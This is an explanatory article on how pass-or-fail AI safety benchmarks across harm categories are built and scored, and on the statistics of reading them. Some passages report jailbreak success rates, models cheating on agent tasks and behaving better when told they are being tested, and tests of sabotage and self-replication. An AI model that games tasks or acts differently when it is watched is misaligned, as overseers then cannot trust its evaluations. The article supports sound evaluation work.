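# Ranking AI Developers on Safety from Pass-or-Fail Results across Harm Categories

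## What does a pass-or-fail safety result record?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write text that helps a user commit fraud, build a weapon or hurt themselves. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many add filters to catch what the training misses. Safety tests check how well these protections work. A tester sends a model prompts that invite a harmful answer, grouped into harm categories (named types of harm, such as fraud, self-harm or chemical weapons). A judge, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides which responses count as failures. The tester can then publish a failure rate for each category or, more simply, a pass or a fail. Readers may count each model's passes and treat the totals as a ranking of the companies that built the models.

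How much a reader can conclude from a pass or fail depends on how the tester reached it, and the tester makes more decisions in doing so than are visible in a column of results.

### From harm category to judgment

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) documents a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The benchmark, also called AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and universities.

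A safety test starts with a list of harms. AILuminate has twelve categories, among them violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation and specialized advice, each with a written definition of an unacceptable response. Other testers use different lists. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford benchmark, has six categories. China's national standard for generative AI has 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert state power and the disclosure of trade secrets. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy because the right response in those areas depends on judgment or context. A model can therefore pass every category on one list without being tested for a harm that another tester considers most important.

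MLCommons hired three suppliers to write the prompts, and they produced 1,000 per category for the official test and another 1,000 per category for a practice set. Some prompts are written as if by a naive user who asks outright, and others as if by a user who knows a little about safeguards and offers a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. None represents an expert attacker who adapts each attempt to the last response, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that such a person would get a substantially higher failure rate. Other testers use software to write prompts. The tool behind *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) generates them from a description of the model and the kind of test the user wants.

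AILuminate sends each prompt once and records one response, with no follow-up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 143 of 210 safety benchmarks (68%) likewise rely on isolated single exchanges. The system being tested varies more. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety filters, since a motivated misuser could do the same. A failure therefore reflects the whole service for a proprietary model, but only the model itself for an open-weight one. Results also depend partly on chance, because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another.

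A judge then marks each response. In AILuminate, the judge is a panel of AI models that labels responses as violating or nonviolating. MLCommons keeps the panel's composition secret so that nobody can get a perfect score by using the same panel to filter a model's responses. The definition of a failure differs a good deal between tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. In HarmEval, a response fails if it raises an ethical concern. In JailbreakBench, it fails only if it contains specific harmful details, and in ForbiddenQuestions, it fails if the model gave some level of answer.

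Even within one benchmark, a failure can mean different things. In AILuminate, a response about weapons fails if it enables, encourages or endorses making one. A response with medical or legal advice fails if it lacks a disclaimer, and the judge ignores whether the advice is correct. Both failures get the same mark. AILuminate also records each failure under the prompt's category, whatever the response contains. If a prompt about defamation draws a response that contains no libel but helps with a nonviolent crime, the failure is recorded under defamation.

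### Four rules for the verdict

For each category, the tester now has the number of responses, *n*, and the number of failures, *k*. The observed failure rate is *k/n*. Testers use one of several rules to turn these numbers into a verdict.

Under a zero-tolerance rule, a single failure fails the whole category. The benchmark by Kaiyom and colleagues includes SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly unsafe requests. Llama 3 70B-Chat and GPT-4 Turbo each refused 99 of them but agreed to write an email persuading strangers to hand over their money. If the set were a single category under zero tolerance, both models would get the same mark as a model that complied with all 100 requests. Kaiyom and colleagues published average scores, which show the difference.

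Testers seldom announce a zero-tolerance rule, but a headline finding can work like one. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbot products against the seven harms named in a Canadian bill, and found that the products could be induced to provide the means to cause harm in six of the seven categories. That finding requires only one successful attack in each category. The Centre's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) gives the success rate as 145 of 420 attacks, or about 35%. It also explains that the audit excluded the seventh harm, child sexual abuse material, for legal reasons. The products therefore failed in every category tested, and the seventh was not a pass.

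A threshold rule tolerates failures up to a set limit. One example is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 2025. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the outputs must be free of all 31 types of risk. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Without this last condition, a model that refused everything would pass. Artificial Analysis guards against this by scoring harmless requests alongside harmful ones. The verdict is "compliant" or "non-compliant." The 90% applies to the pooled sample, and the question bank may hold as few as 20 questions on trade secrets out of a required minimum of 2,000, so a model could give a bad answer to every one of those and still meet the 90% requirement.

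Under one of the other two rules, a tester compares a model with a reference model. Most of AILuminate's grades work this way, since MLCommons sets them relative to two accessible systems. Under the other rule, experts weigh whatever evidence they have and give a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades this way, after seven outside reviewers had worked through 37 indicators, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

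The same responses can pass or fail depending on the rule. A model with three failures in 100 responses fails under zero tolerance but passes under a 90% threshold. If the rule compares it with a reference model, the result depends on how the reference model did.

### Twelve categories, 100 prompts each

The running example is a made-up test with twelve harm categories, as in AILuminate, 100 prompts in each category, and a zero-tolerance rule. One hundred is realistic, though on the high side. The seven content categories of HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful prompts, hold between 22 and 100 prompts each, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

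Let *p* be the model's true failure rate in a category. This is the share of responses that would be failures if the tester could go on drawing prompts in the same way forever. It belongs to that way of drawing prompts as much as to the model, and plain questions and clever attacks will give the same model different true rates. The chance that one response is not a failure is 1 − *p*. To pass, the model needs this to happen *n* times running, so the chance of passing the category is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *n* = 100:

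| True failure rate *p* | Chance of passing one category | Average passes out of twelve, if *p* is the same in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 10.9 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 7.3 |
| 1% | 37% | 4.4 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.1 |

Nearly all of the change in the chance of a fail verdict occurs between per-prompt failure rates of 0.1% and 3%. Above that range, a model that fails on 5% of prompts gets much the same row of fails as one that fails on half of them. The formula assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent. A hundred rewordings of one question would not be independent, since a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on others.

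Under attack, some current models have failure rates between 0.1% and 3%, and others fail more often. Gray Swan, a company that specializes in safety testing, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt with a jailbreak (an input designed to get past a model's safeguards) succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 reports put that chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. If each attempt is treated as one of the 100 prompts in the formula, Astra would pass the chemical category about one time in four, and Neon about one time in 350. Both would almost certainly fail the biological category, Astra 95% of the time and Neon more than 99%, even though attacks on Neon succeed about twice as often. These rates are for deliberate attacks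 and should not be expected in ordinary use.

The tester cannot observe *p* directly and must estimate it from *k* failures in *n* responses. Three failures in 100 give an observed rate of 3%, but models with quite different true rates could easily have produced them. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5% for three failures in 100, and from about 2% to 4.3% for 30 in 1,000, although the observed rate is the same. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so a biased judge or unrealistic prompts can put the whole range in the wrong place. A result recorded only as "fail" omits *k*, so readers cannot calculate the interval.

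### How common binary scoring is

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the proportion of binary outcomes as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, drawn from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgment or an AI model's labels, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues also found that benchmarks typically publish a single figure without a confidence interval, and they would prefer testers to write "observed frequency" rather than "probability." They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative, but a few miscoded cases would not change the overall pattern.

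A benchmark that labels each response harmful or harmless can still report that 3% were harmful, which is much more informative than a fail, so the 79% is not the share of tests that use pass-or-fail categories. Information is lost when the judge reduces a response to yes or no, and again when the tester reduces a category to pass or fail. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* illustrates the first loss. It takes HELM Safety's data, in which two AI judges rate each response on a five-point scale, and counts a response as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. By that standard, 67% of HarmBench responses pass. The remaining third includes both responses that one judge thought slightly imperfect and responses that gave the user everything they asked for.

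### Three claims from one table

Suppose the model in the running example fails nine of its twelve categories. People will want to draw three conclusions, which the table supports to very different degrees: that the model failed the test, that the model is unsafe, and that its developer is worse than a rival whose model failed four categories.

If the judge was right, a fail in the table means that the model failed this particular test. The result should be reported with the details of the test because, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue, a safety score is a property of the whole procedure that produced it, not of the model alone. One of these details is the model's version. Kaiyom and colleagues ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and specified that they meant the release of June 20, 2024, not the newer one released under the same name that October.

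To call the model unsafe, one has to know how often people make such requests, how bad the resulting harm would be, and how much of it is tolerable, none of which is in the table. An example from Yu and colleagues shows how much a test result can differ from the risk in actual use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts in one benchmark. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, its failure rate is 2.2%, and it would fail a 100-prompt category about nine times in ten if one failure were enough to fail the category. But in a collection of real chatbot conversations, only about five requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 queries. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on scale, since a service with 100 million queries a day would see about 1,100 unrefused self-harm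 requests daily.

The claim about developers is the hardest to support from the table, and it is the one that news coverage makes soonest. In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published a test of ten chatbots, using accounts that posed as 13-year-olds, and found that eight had helped to plan violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that Perplexity and Meta AI "led the failure rankings." Both had helped in nearly every exchange, so their failure rates do distinguish them from a chatbot that seldom helped. A table that gives only verdicts does not support that distinction. In the running example, two models that both have a true failure rate of 1% would get different verdicts in any given category 46% of the time. A developer may also sell several models, of which the tester tried only one.

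## What does a category with no detected failure show?

The model in the running example failed nine of its twelve categories and passed the other three. In each of those three, the judge read 100 responses and marked none as a failure. The observed failure rate is therefore 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A model with a true rate of 0.1% or even 1% would often produce no failures in 100 responses, so this result is consistent with a range of true rates. A tester can calculate a reasonable upper limit for that range.

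### The highest plausible rate

The chance of a clean result on *n* prompts, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls as the true rate *p* rises. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which this chance is down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a true failure rate above this value would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. The value is therefore an upper bound on the true rate, with 95% confidence.

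Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule works well for samples of more than about 30.

| Prompts, none with a failure | Upper bound on the true rate | Failures per million requests at the bound |
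|---|---|---|
| 22 (the smallest HarmBench category) | 12.7% | 127,000 |
| 100 (a category in the running example) | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 520 (all of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 (a category in AILuminate's official test) | 0.30% | 3,000 |

These bounds put the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The intervals given earlier for three failures in 100 split it between two sides. Calculated that way, the upper bound for 100 responses with no detected failures would be 3.6%.

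The million requests in the last column are all requests like those in the test, not a million uses of any kind. If five requests in 10,000 concern self-harm, as in the chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues cite, then a clean result on 100 self-harm prompts is consistent with up to about 15 failures per million queries overall. This calculation also assumes that real users' self-harm requests closely resemble the test prompts.

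Medical researchers have used the rule of three for decades, mostly as a warning. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications. Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, concerns a contrast agent that radiologists inject before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has been given to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate. The old agent would also have caused no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record hardly helps a doctor choose between them.

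### A bound is not an estimate

It would be just as wrong to report that the model in the running example fails on 3% of prompts in the categories it passed. The 3% is an upper bound on the failure rate, and it depends only on the number of prompts, so a nearly perfect model and a mediocre one that got lucky receive the same bound. In drug safety, where regulators require the rule of three for side effects that nobody has observed, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the paradox that a side effect that never occurred can be listed as more frequent than it really is.

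When tests differ in size, a zero-tolerance rule can pass the one that gives weaker assurance. Zero failures in 100 prompts counts as a pass and gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, while three failures in 1,000 prompts counts as a fail and gives an upper bound of about 0.8%.

Winkler and colleagues show how using the bound in a further calculation can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on how often the test gives a false positive, and no false positive had ever occurred. If the false-positive rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder, but if it was at the rule-of-three bound, the chance was less than 2%. Winkler and colleagues combined the record with what medical experts knew about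 the test and estimated the chance at about 5%, so the supposedly cautious bound had made the disorder look less likely.

They recommend starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate before any data are collected, and updating it with the results. For the contrast agent, they assume that the average prior risk equals the old agent's and that there is a 95% chance the new risk is under 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. Most of that improvement comes from the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior should also doubt the 0.11%. The developer of a new AI model and its critics may start from very different priors, so it makes sense to publish the bound and let each side update its own prior.

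### How often a flawed model passes

The bound uses a clean result to limit the true failure rate. One can also choose an unacceptable failure rate and calculate how often the test would miss it. Kaur (2026) does this for eight published sets of test prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. Kaur calls a clean result from a model with a real failure rate "false certification."

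A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests, has a 73% chance of showing no failures on a test with 313 prompts, the size of the benchmark StrongREJECT. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 59%. It takes about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5% and about 4,600 to bring it below 1%. The largest set that Kaur examined has 2,100. If the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance below 5%, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

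Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but readers can check each of these figures by calculating (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur acknowledges that the true rates are assumed rather than measured. The prompt counts are for whole benchmarks, so the results don't apply directly to harm categories. HarmBench's 400 prompts are enough to detect a true failure rate of 1%, but a model with that rate would show no failures in the benchmark's 22-prompt category 80% of the time.

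### Strong evidence about common failures, weak evidence about rare ones

Kaur measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind by comparing two hypotheses about the model, one with a worrying failure rate and one with half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Multiplying the odds of the worrying hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 nearly rules out the worrying hypothesis.

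For 520 prompts, and a reader who begins by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

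In the top row, the higher rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing none is informative. In the bottom row, neither rate would normally produce any failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none tells the reader almost nothing about which rate is right. Yet a rate of 0.01% means 100 failures per million requests, which could matter a great deal if each failure is a working recipe for a nerve agent.

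The ratio also implies, oddly, that a single failure can make the higher failure rate less likely. Suppose the 520-prompt test finds exactly one failure. In the top row, that is far fewer than expected at a 1% rate, so the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 13%. In the middle row, one failure raises that probability from 50% to 61%. A zero-tolerance rule fails the category in both cases, so it can fail a model on data that make the lower rate more likely. The failure still matters, because a harmful answer that the tester can reproduce proves that the model can give it, which no number of clean responses could have ruled out.

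The number of prompts a tester needs also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator should want a likelihood ratio of 1/100 before approving a release. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure if the failure rate that worries the regulator is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

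Kaur judges that budgets make testing with more than 100,000 fixed prompts impractical. With that many prompts, finding no failures can halve the odds of a worrying failure rate only if that rate is above roughly 0.0014%. Testing ordinary software has a similar practical limit. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion from failure-free runs alone takes about three billion runs.

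### Two ways to misread a clean result

The more common mistake is to read "we detected no failures" as "the model is safe in this category." Readers can guard against it only if the tester publishes the number of prompts, because they need that number to compute an upper bound on the failure rate. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact count of trials. Instead of "no harmful outputs," a developer can easily write that it found no failures in 520 prompts and that the true rate for such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

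A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of a 1% failure rate, as against 0.5%, by a factor of almost 14. Many failure rates of practical interest are at least 1%, including Gray Swan's figures for jailbreak attempts on Astra and Neon in the chemical weapons category. A few hundred independent attempts of the same kind would very probably produce at least one failure in either model. Some critics nonetheless dismiss clean results altogether, and Kaur's paper is largely an argument against such results. But Kaur doesn't claim that failures in any particular category of harm are too rare to test for, and for most categories nobody has measured how rare they are.

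A tester can also learn more from each trial by attacking with more skill. Suppose an expert given a day would break through a weak model's safeguards 90% of the time and a strong model's 10% of the time. If the expert fails, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Reaching the same ratio with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the weak model fails on 0.1% of them and the strong model on 0.05%. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, not measurements of real experts. The expert's attempt is informative because the two success rates are far apart. If the expert broke strong models 85% of the time, the ratio would be only two thirds, because a day without success would then be mostly bad luck.

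To measure the gap, the tester has to try the same attack on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the success rate against them. The tester also has to count trials carefully, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

### What the formula leaves out

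This arithmetic concerns the model's behavior, as the judge marked it, on prompts like those in the test. It also assumes the prompts are independent.

Real users may word their requests differently from testers. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. A large difference is expected because most real queries are innocent, and Kaur concedes that the benchmarks might still resemble the requests of real attackers. No large public collection of such requests seems to exist, so a tester has to assume that the bound also holds for real misuse. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not make that assumption safer.

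What a result of zero detected failures shows depends on how reliably the judge detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with zero adverse events to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. If a judge catches only half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the model's failure rate after 100 clean responses is about 6% instead of 3%.

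The model may also recognize the test and behave better because of it. Suppose a model would fail on 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognizes nine out of ten test prompts and refuses all of those. Its failure rate in the test is then 1%, and it passes a 100-prompt category 37% of the time. A long enough test would detect a failure unless the model recognized every prompt.

A recent finding suggests that a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating on a task. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57%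 to 53%. peralice did the work in only a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also covers only cheating in one environment, so it is at most a hint about how the model answers requests for weapons or fraud.

Results from other models are mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' performance in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with their performance in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognized a test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed its performance in opposite directions. A prompt that asks directly for bomb-making instructions presumably reveals the test's purpose,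 so this effect may influence harm-category tests more than the long tasks that Hsu and Arnesen studied.

It is also hard to establish that recognizing a test causes a model to refuse. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located about 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changes when the model writes that it is being tested. When the researchers held those neurons at their usual level, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. This does not prove that the model had been refusing because it recognized the test, since refusals also fell in responses where it had not mentioned one, and the written remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop arose because the same neurons feed directly into refusal. The experiment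 does not show how many of QwQ-32B's refusals would disappear in real use.

Testers can at least report the uncertainty. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it added that this was "not sufficient to conclude" that models would never do so in real conditions. All the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to.

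### Agents that act over many steps

The tests discussed so far pair one prompt with one response. An AI agent instead works through a task in many steps, and some of the most serious harms, such as an agent setting itself up on outside computers, would require a long series of them. Agents rarely complete such tasks, so testers often break a task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared position before each milestone, let it try several times, and record whether it reaches the milestone. The agent's success counts as a safety failure in these tests, so a clean result means that the agent never succeeded.

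Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. They show that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model made ten unaided attempts at each milestone and failed all 40.

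The formula for zero failures also works for zero passes. If the agent had the same chance *p* of passing each milestone, 40 misses in a row would have probability (1 − *p*)^40. At the 97.5% confidence level that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use, the upper bound on *p* is 8.8%, the value at which this probability equals 0.025. An agent with an 8.8% chance at every milestone would pass all four in a row about six times in 100,000.

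Suppose the agent can try repeatedly, and each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing the task grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The 40 misses are then enough to show that this chance stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 misses show a chance below 1% for only up to ten attempts. With 169 attempts and an 8.8% chance of success at each, an agent that keeps its progress would finish the task more than 99.9% of the time.

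The difference is even larger when the requirements are strict. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task, a tester needs about 1,200 clean trials if failures erase all the agent's progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Tasks fall in between if only some milestones save progress. An agent that writes its work to disk, or that can pick up where an earlier copy left off, is probably closer to the case in which failures erase nothing.

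These guarantees rest on assumptions that the test does not check. The agent must have no better chance of reaching a milestone in real use than it had from the prepared position, whatever has happened before. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if some hidden circumstance makes all its attempts succeed or fail together. Every route to the goal must also pass through every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates built from milestones can be lower than an agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

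## How do the choice and number of prompts change the verdict?

Under a zero-tolerance rule, every additional prompt gives a model another chance to fail, so a longer test is harder to pass. With the running example's 100 prompts per category, a model with a true failure rate of 5% will usually fail all twelve categories. With only 10 prompts per category, the same model would pass about seven of the twelve categories.

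| True failure rate | Average passes out of twelve, 10 prompts each | 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.9 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 4.4 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 7.2 | 0.1 | almost 0 |

A model that fails on 1% of prompts is about as likely to pass the 10-prompt test as a model that fails on 0.1% is to pass the 100-prompt test. Two testers using different numbers of prompts can therefore report very different pass counts for the same model, even if they agree on how it behaves.

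### Categories of unequal size

Even within a single test, a model with the same failure rate in every category is less likely to get a clean result in the categories with more prompts. HarmBench has 100 prompts about copyright. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives the sizes of the other six categories: 67 prompts on cybercrime, 65 each on illegal activities and misinformation, 56 on chemical and biological threats, 25 on harassment and 22 on miscellaneous harms. Suppose a model fails on 3% of prompts in every category. Its chance of a clean result is 51% for miscellaneous harms, 13% for cybercrime and 5% for copyright. A reader who saw only the pass-or-fail results might conclude that the model handles cybercrime worse than miscellaneous harms, when the test just had three times as many prompts about cybercrime.

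The paper reports results for three versions of the model Mistral-Large in the six smaller categories. Three of the 18 results had no failures, all in the two smallest categories. The small number of prompts is probably not the only reason, since even the most compliant version helped with only one of the 25 harassment requests. But one version failed on none of the 22 miscellaneous prompts and on one of the 65 about illegal activities. A zero-tolerance rule would pass it on miscellaneous harms and fail it on illegal activities, even though the upper bound on its failure rate is higher for miscellaneous harms (12.7%) than for illegal activities (about 7%).

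Giving every category the same number of prompts, as AILuminate does, removes this problem. A threshold on the failure rate mostly removes it too, though luck still affects the verdict more in categories with fewer prompts.

### What the prompts stand for

A failure rate depends on how the prompts were chosen, so the tester should be able to say what the prompts are a sample of. This is not obvious for HarmBench. According to *HarmBench* (2024), its creators had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies and then wrote, by hand, requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, and made sure that a good share of the rest asked for more than a search engine could easily supply. They did not choose requests by how often people make them. A 5% failure rate on HarmBench therefore means only that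 the model failed on 5% of the requests in this list, and the creators could have changed the figure by writing more requests of a kind the model handles badly.

Prompts can instead represent ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, suggest drawing them from past conversations or from a small trial release. Evaluators can then multiply the failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures a service will produce, as long as its users keep asking for the same things. But dangerous requests are rare in ordinary conversation, so a random sample of a few thousand prompts may contain none about nerve agents.

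Many testers use attacks that have already been published. The failure rate then measures how well a model resists those attacks, and it depends on which ones the test includes.

Testers also build tests from prompts that earlier models failed, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. This selection can make one model look less safe than another that is equally safe. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. A tester runs the first model on the pool and keeps only the prompts it failed. If the first model fails on those prompts every time, its failure rate on the new test is 100%, while the second model's is about 1%. The distortion is smaller if the original failures were partly due to chance, since the first model will then refuse some of those prompts when retested.

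Even with a fixed pool, results depend on which prompts the tester draws. *Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) tested seven models in nine runs between April 10 and May 22, 2026. Each run used 400 adversarial prompts from a pool of 26,113, or about 18 for each of 22 risk categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 7% of the prompts on April 12, 2.75% on April 14 and 7.25% on May 16. The other three models that took part in all nine runs also improved sharply between April 12 and April 14. Four models from two companies are unlikely to have all become safer in the same two days, so the April 14 prompts were probably easier.

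The choice of prompts can also decide which model ranks first. Naik ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most resistant model, with an average failure rate of 3.79% over six runs, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 4.00% over five. Flash's extra run was easy for nearly every model. Over the five runs that included both models, Flash averages 4.05%, which puts Opus first. The gap is tiny either way, though a ranking would still place one model above the other.

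### A hundred prompts that are really eighteen

The formulas so far assume that prompts are independent, but testers often write a few templates and fill in the blanks. For example, they might reuse one cover story about a chemistry teacher with ten different substances.

Statisticians describe the dependence with a correlation, ρ, between the results of two prompts from the same template. At ρ = 0, one result carries no information about the other, and at ρ = 1 they always agree. If *n* prompts come from templates with *m* prompts each, they estimate the failure rate about as precisely as this many independent prompts:

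*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 100 prompts come from ten templates, with ten prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent prompts. If a model passes all 100, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 15%, compared with about 3% if the prompts were independent.

The 15% is a rough guide, because the formula describes the precision of an observed rate, not the chance of zero failures. That chance depends on how failure rates vary from template to template. The beta-binomial model, a standard assumption about this variation, gives a bound of about 10% for the same numbers. Under that assumption, an AI model with a true failure rate of 3% gets a clean result 41% of the time, compared with 5% if all 100 prompts are independent. Repetitive prompts therefore make a zero-tolerance test considerably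 easier to pass.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how repetitive AdvBench is by scoring the similarity of every pair of its prompts from 0 to 1. More than 45% of the 520 prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another prompt. With the cutoff at 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at 0.85.

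Comparing prompts by spelling reveals much less overlap. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, pooled the two benchmarks and deleted prompts whose spelling was at least 90% alike, which left 491 of AdvBench's 520 and 385 of HarmBench's 400. The results don't contradict each other, because two requests can share a meaning without sharing many letters. Neither result measures ρ, which requires checking whether models succeed or fail together on similar prompts. Testers can easily do this once they have the responses, and could report ρ alongside the failure rate.

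### Prompts that developers can train on

Anyone can download HarmBench, including the developers whose models it tests. It has 510 requests, some with images. It sets aside 100 for tuning, and developers are asked not to tune on the other 410 or on close equivalents, but this rule can't be enforced. A developer may also break it by accident, since published requests and discussions of them end up in training data gathered from the web.

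Using published prompts instead of new ones could greatly change a verdict. If a model fails on 5% of new prompts but only 0.5% of published ones, its chance of passing a 100-prompt category is 0.6% with the new prompts and 61% with the published ones.

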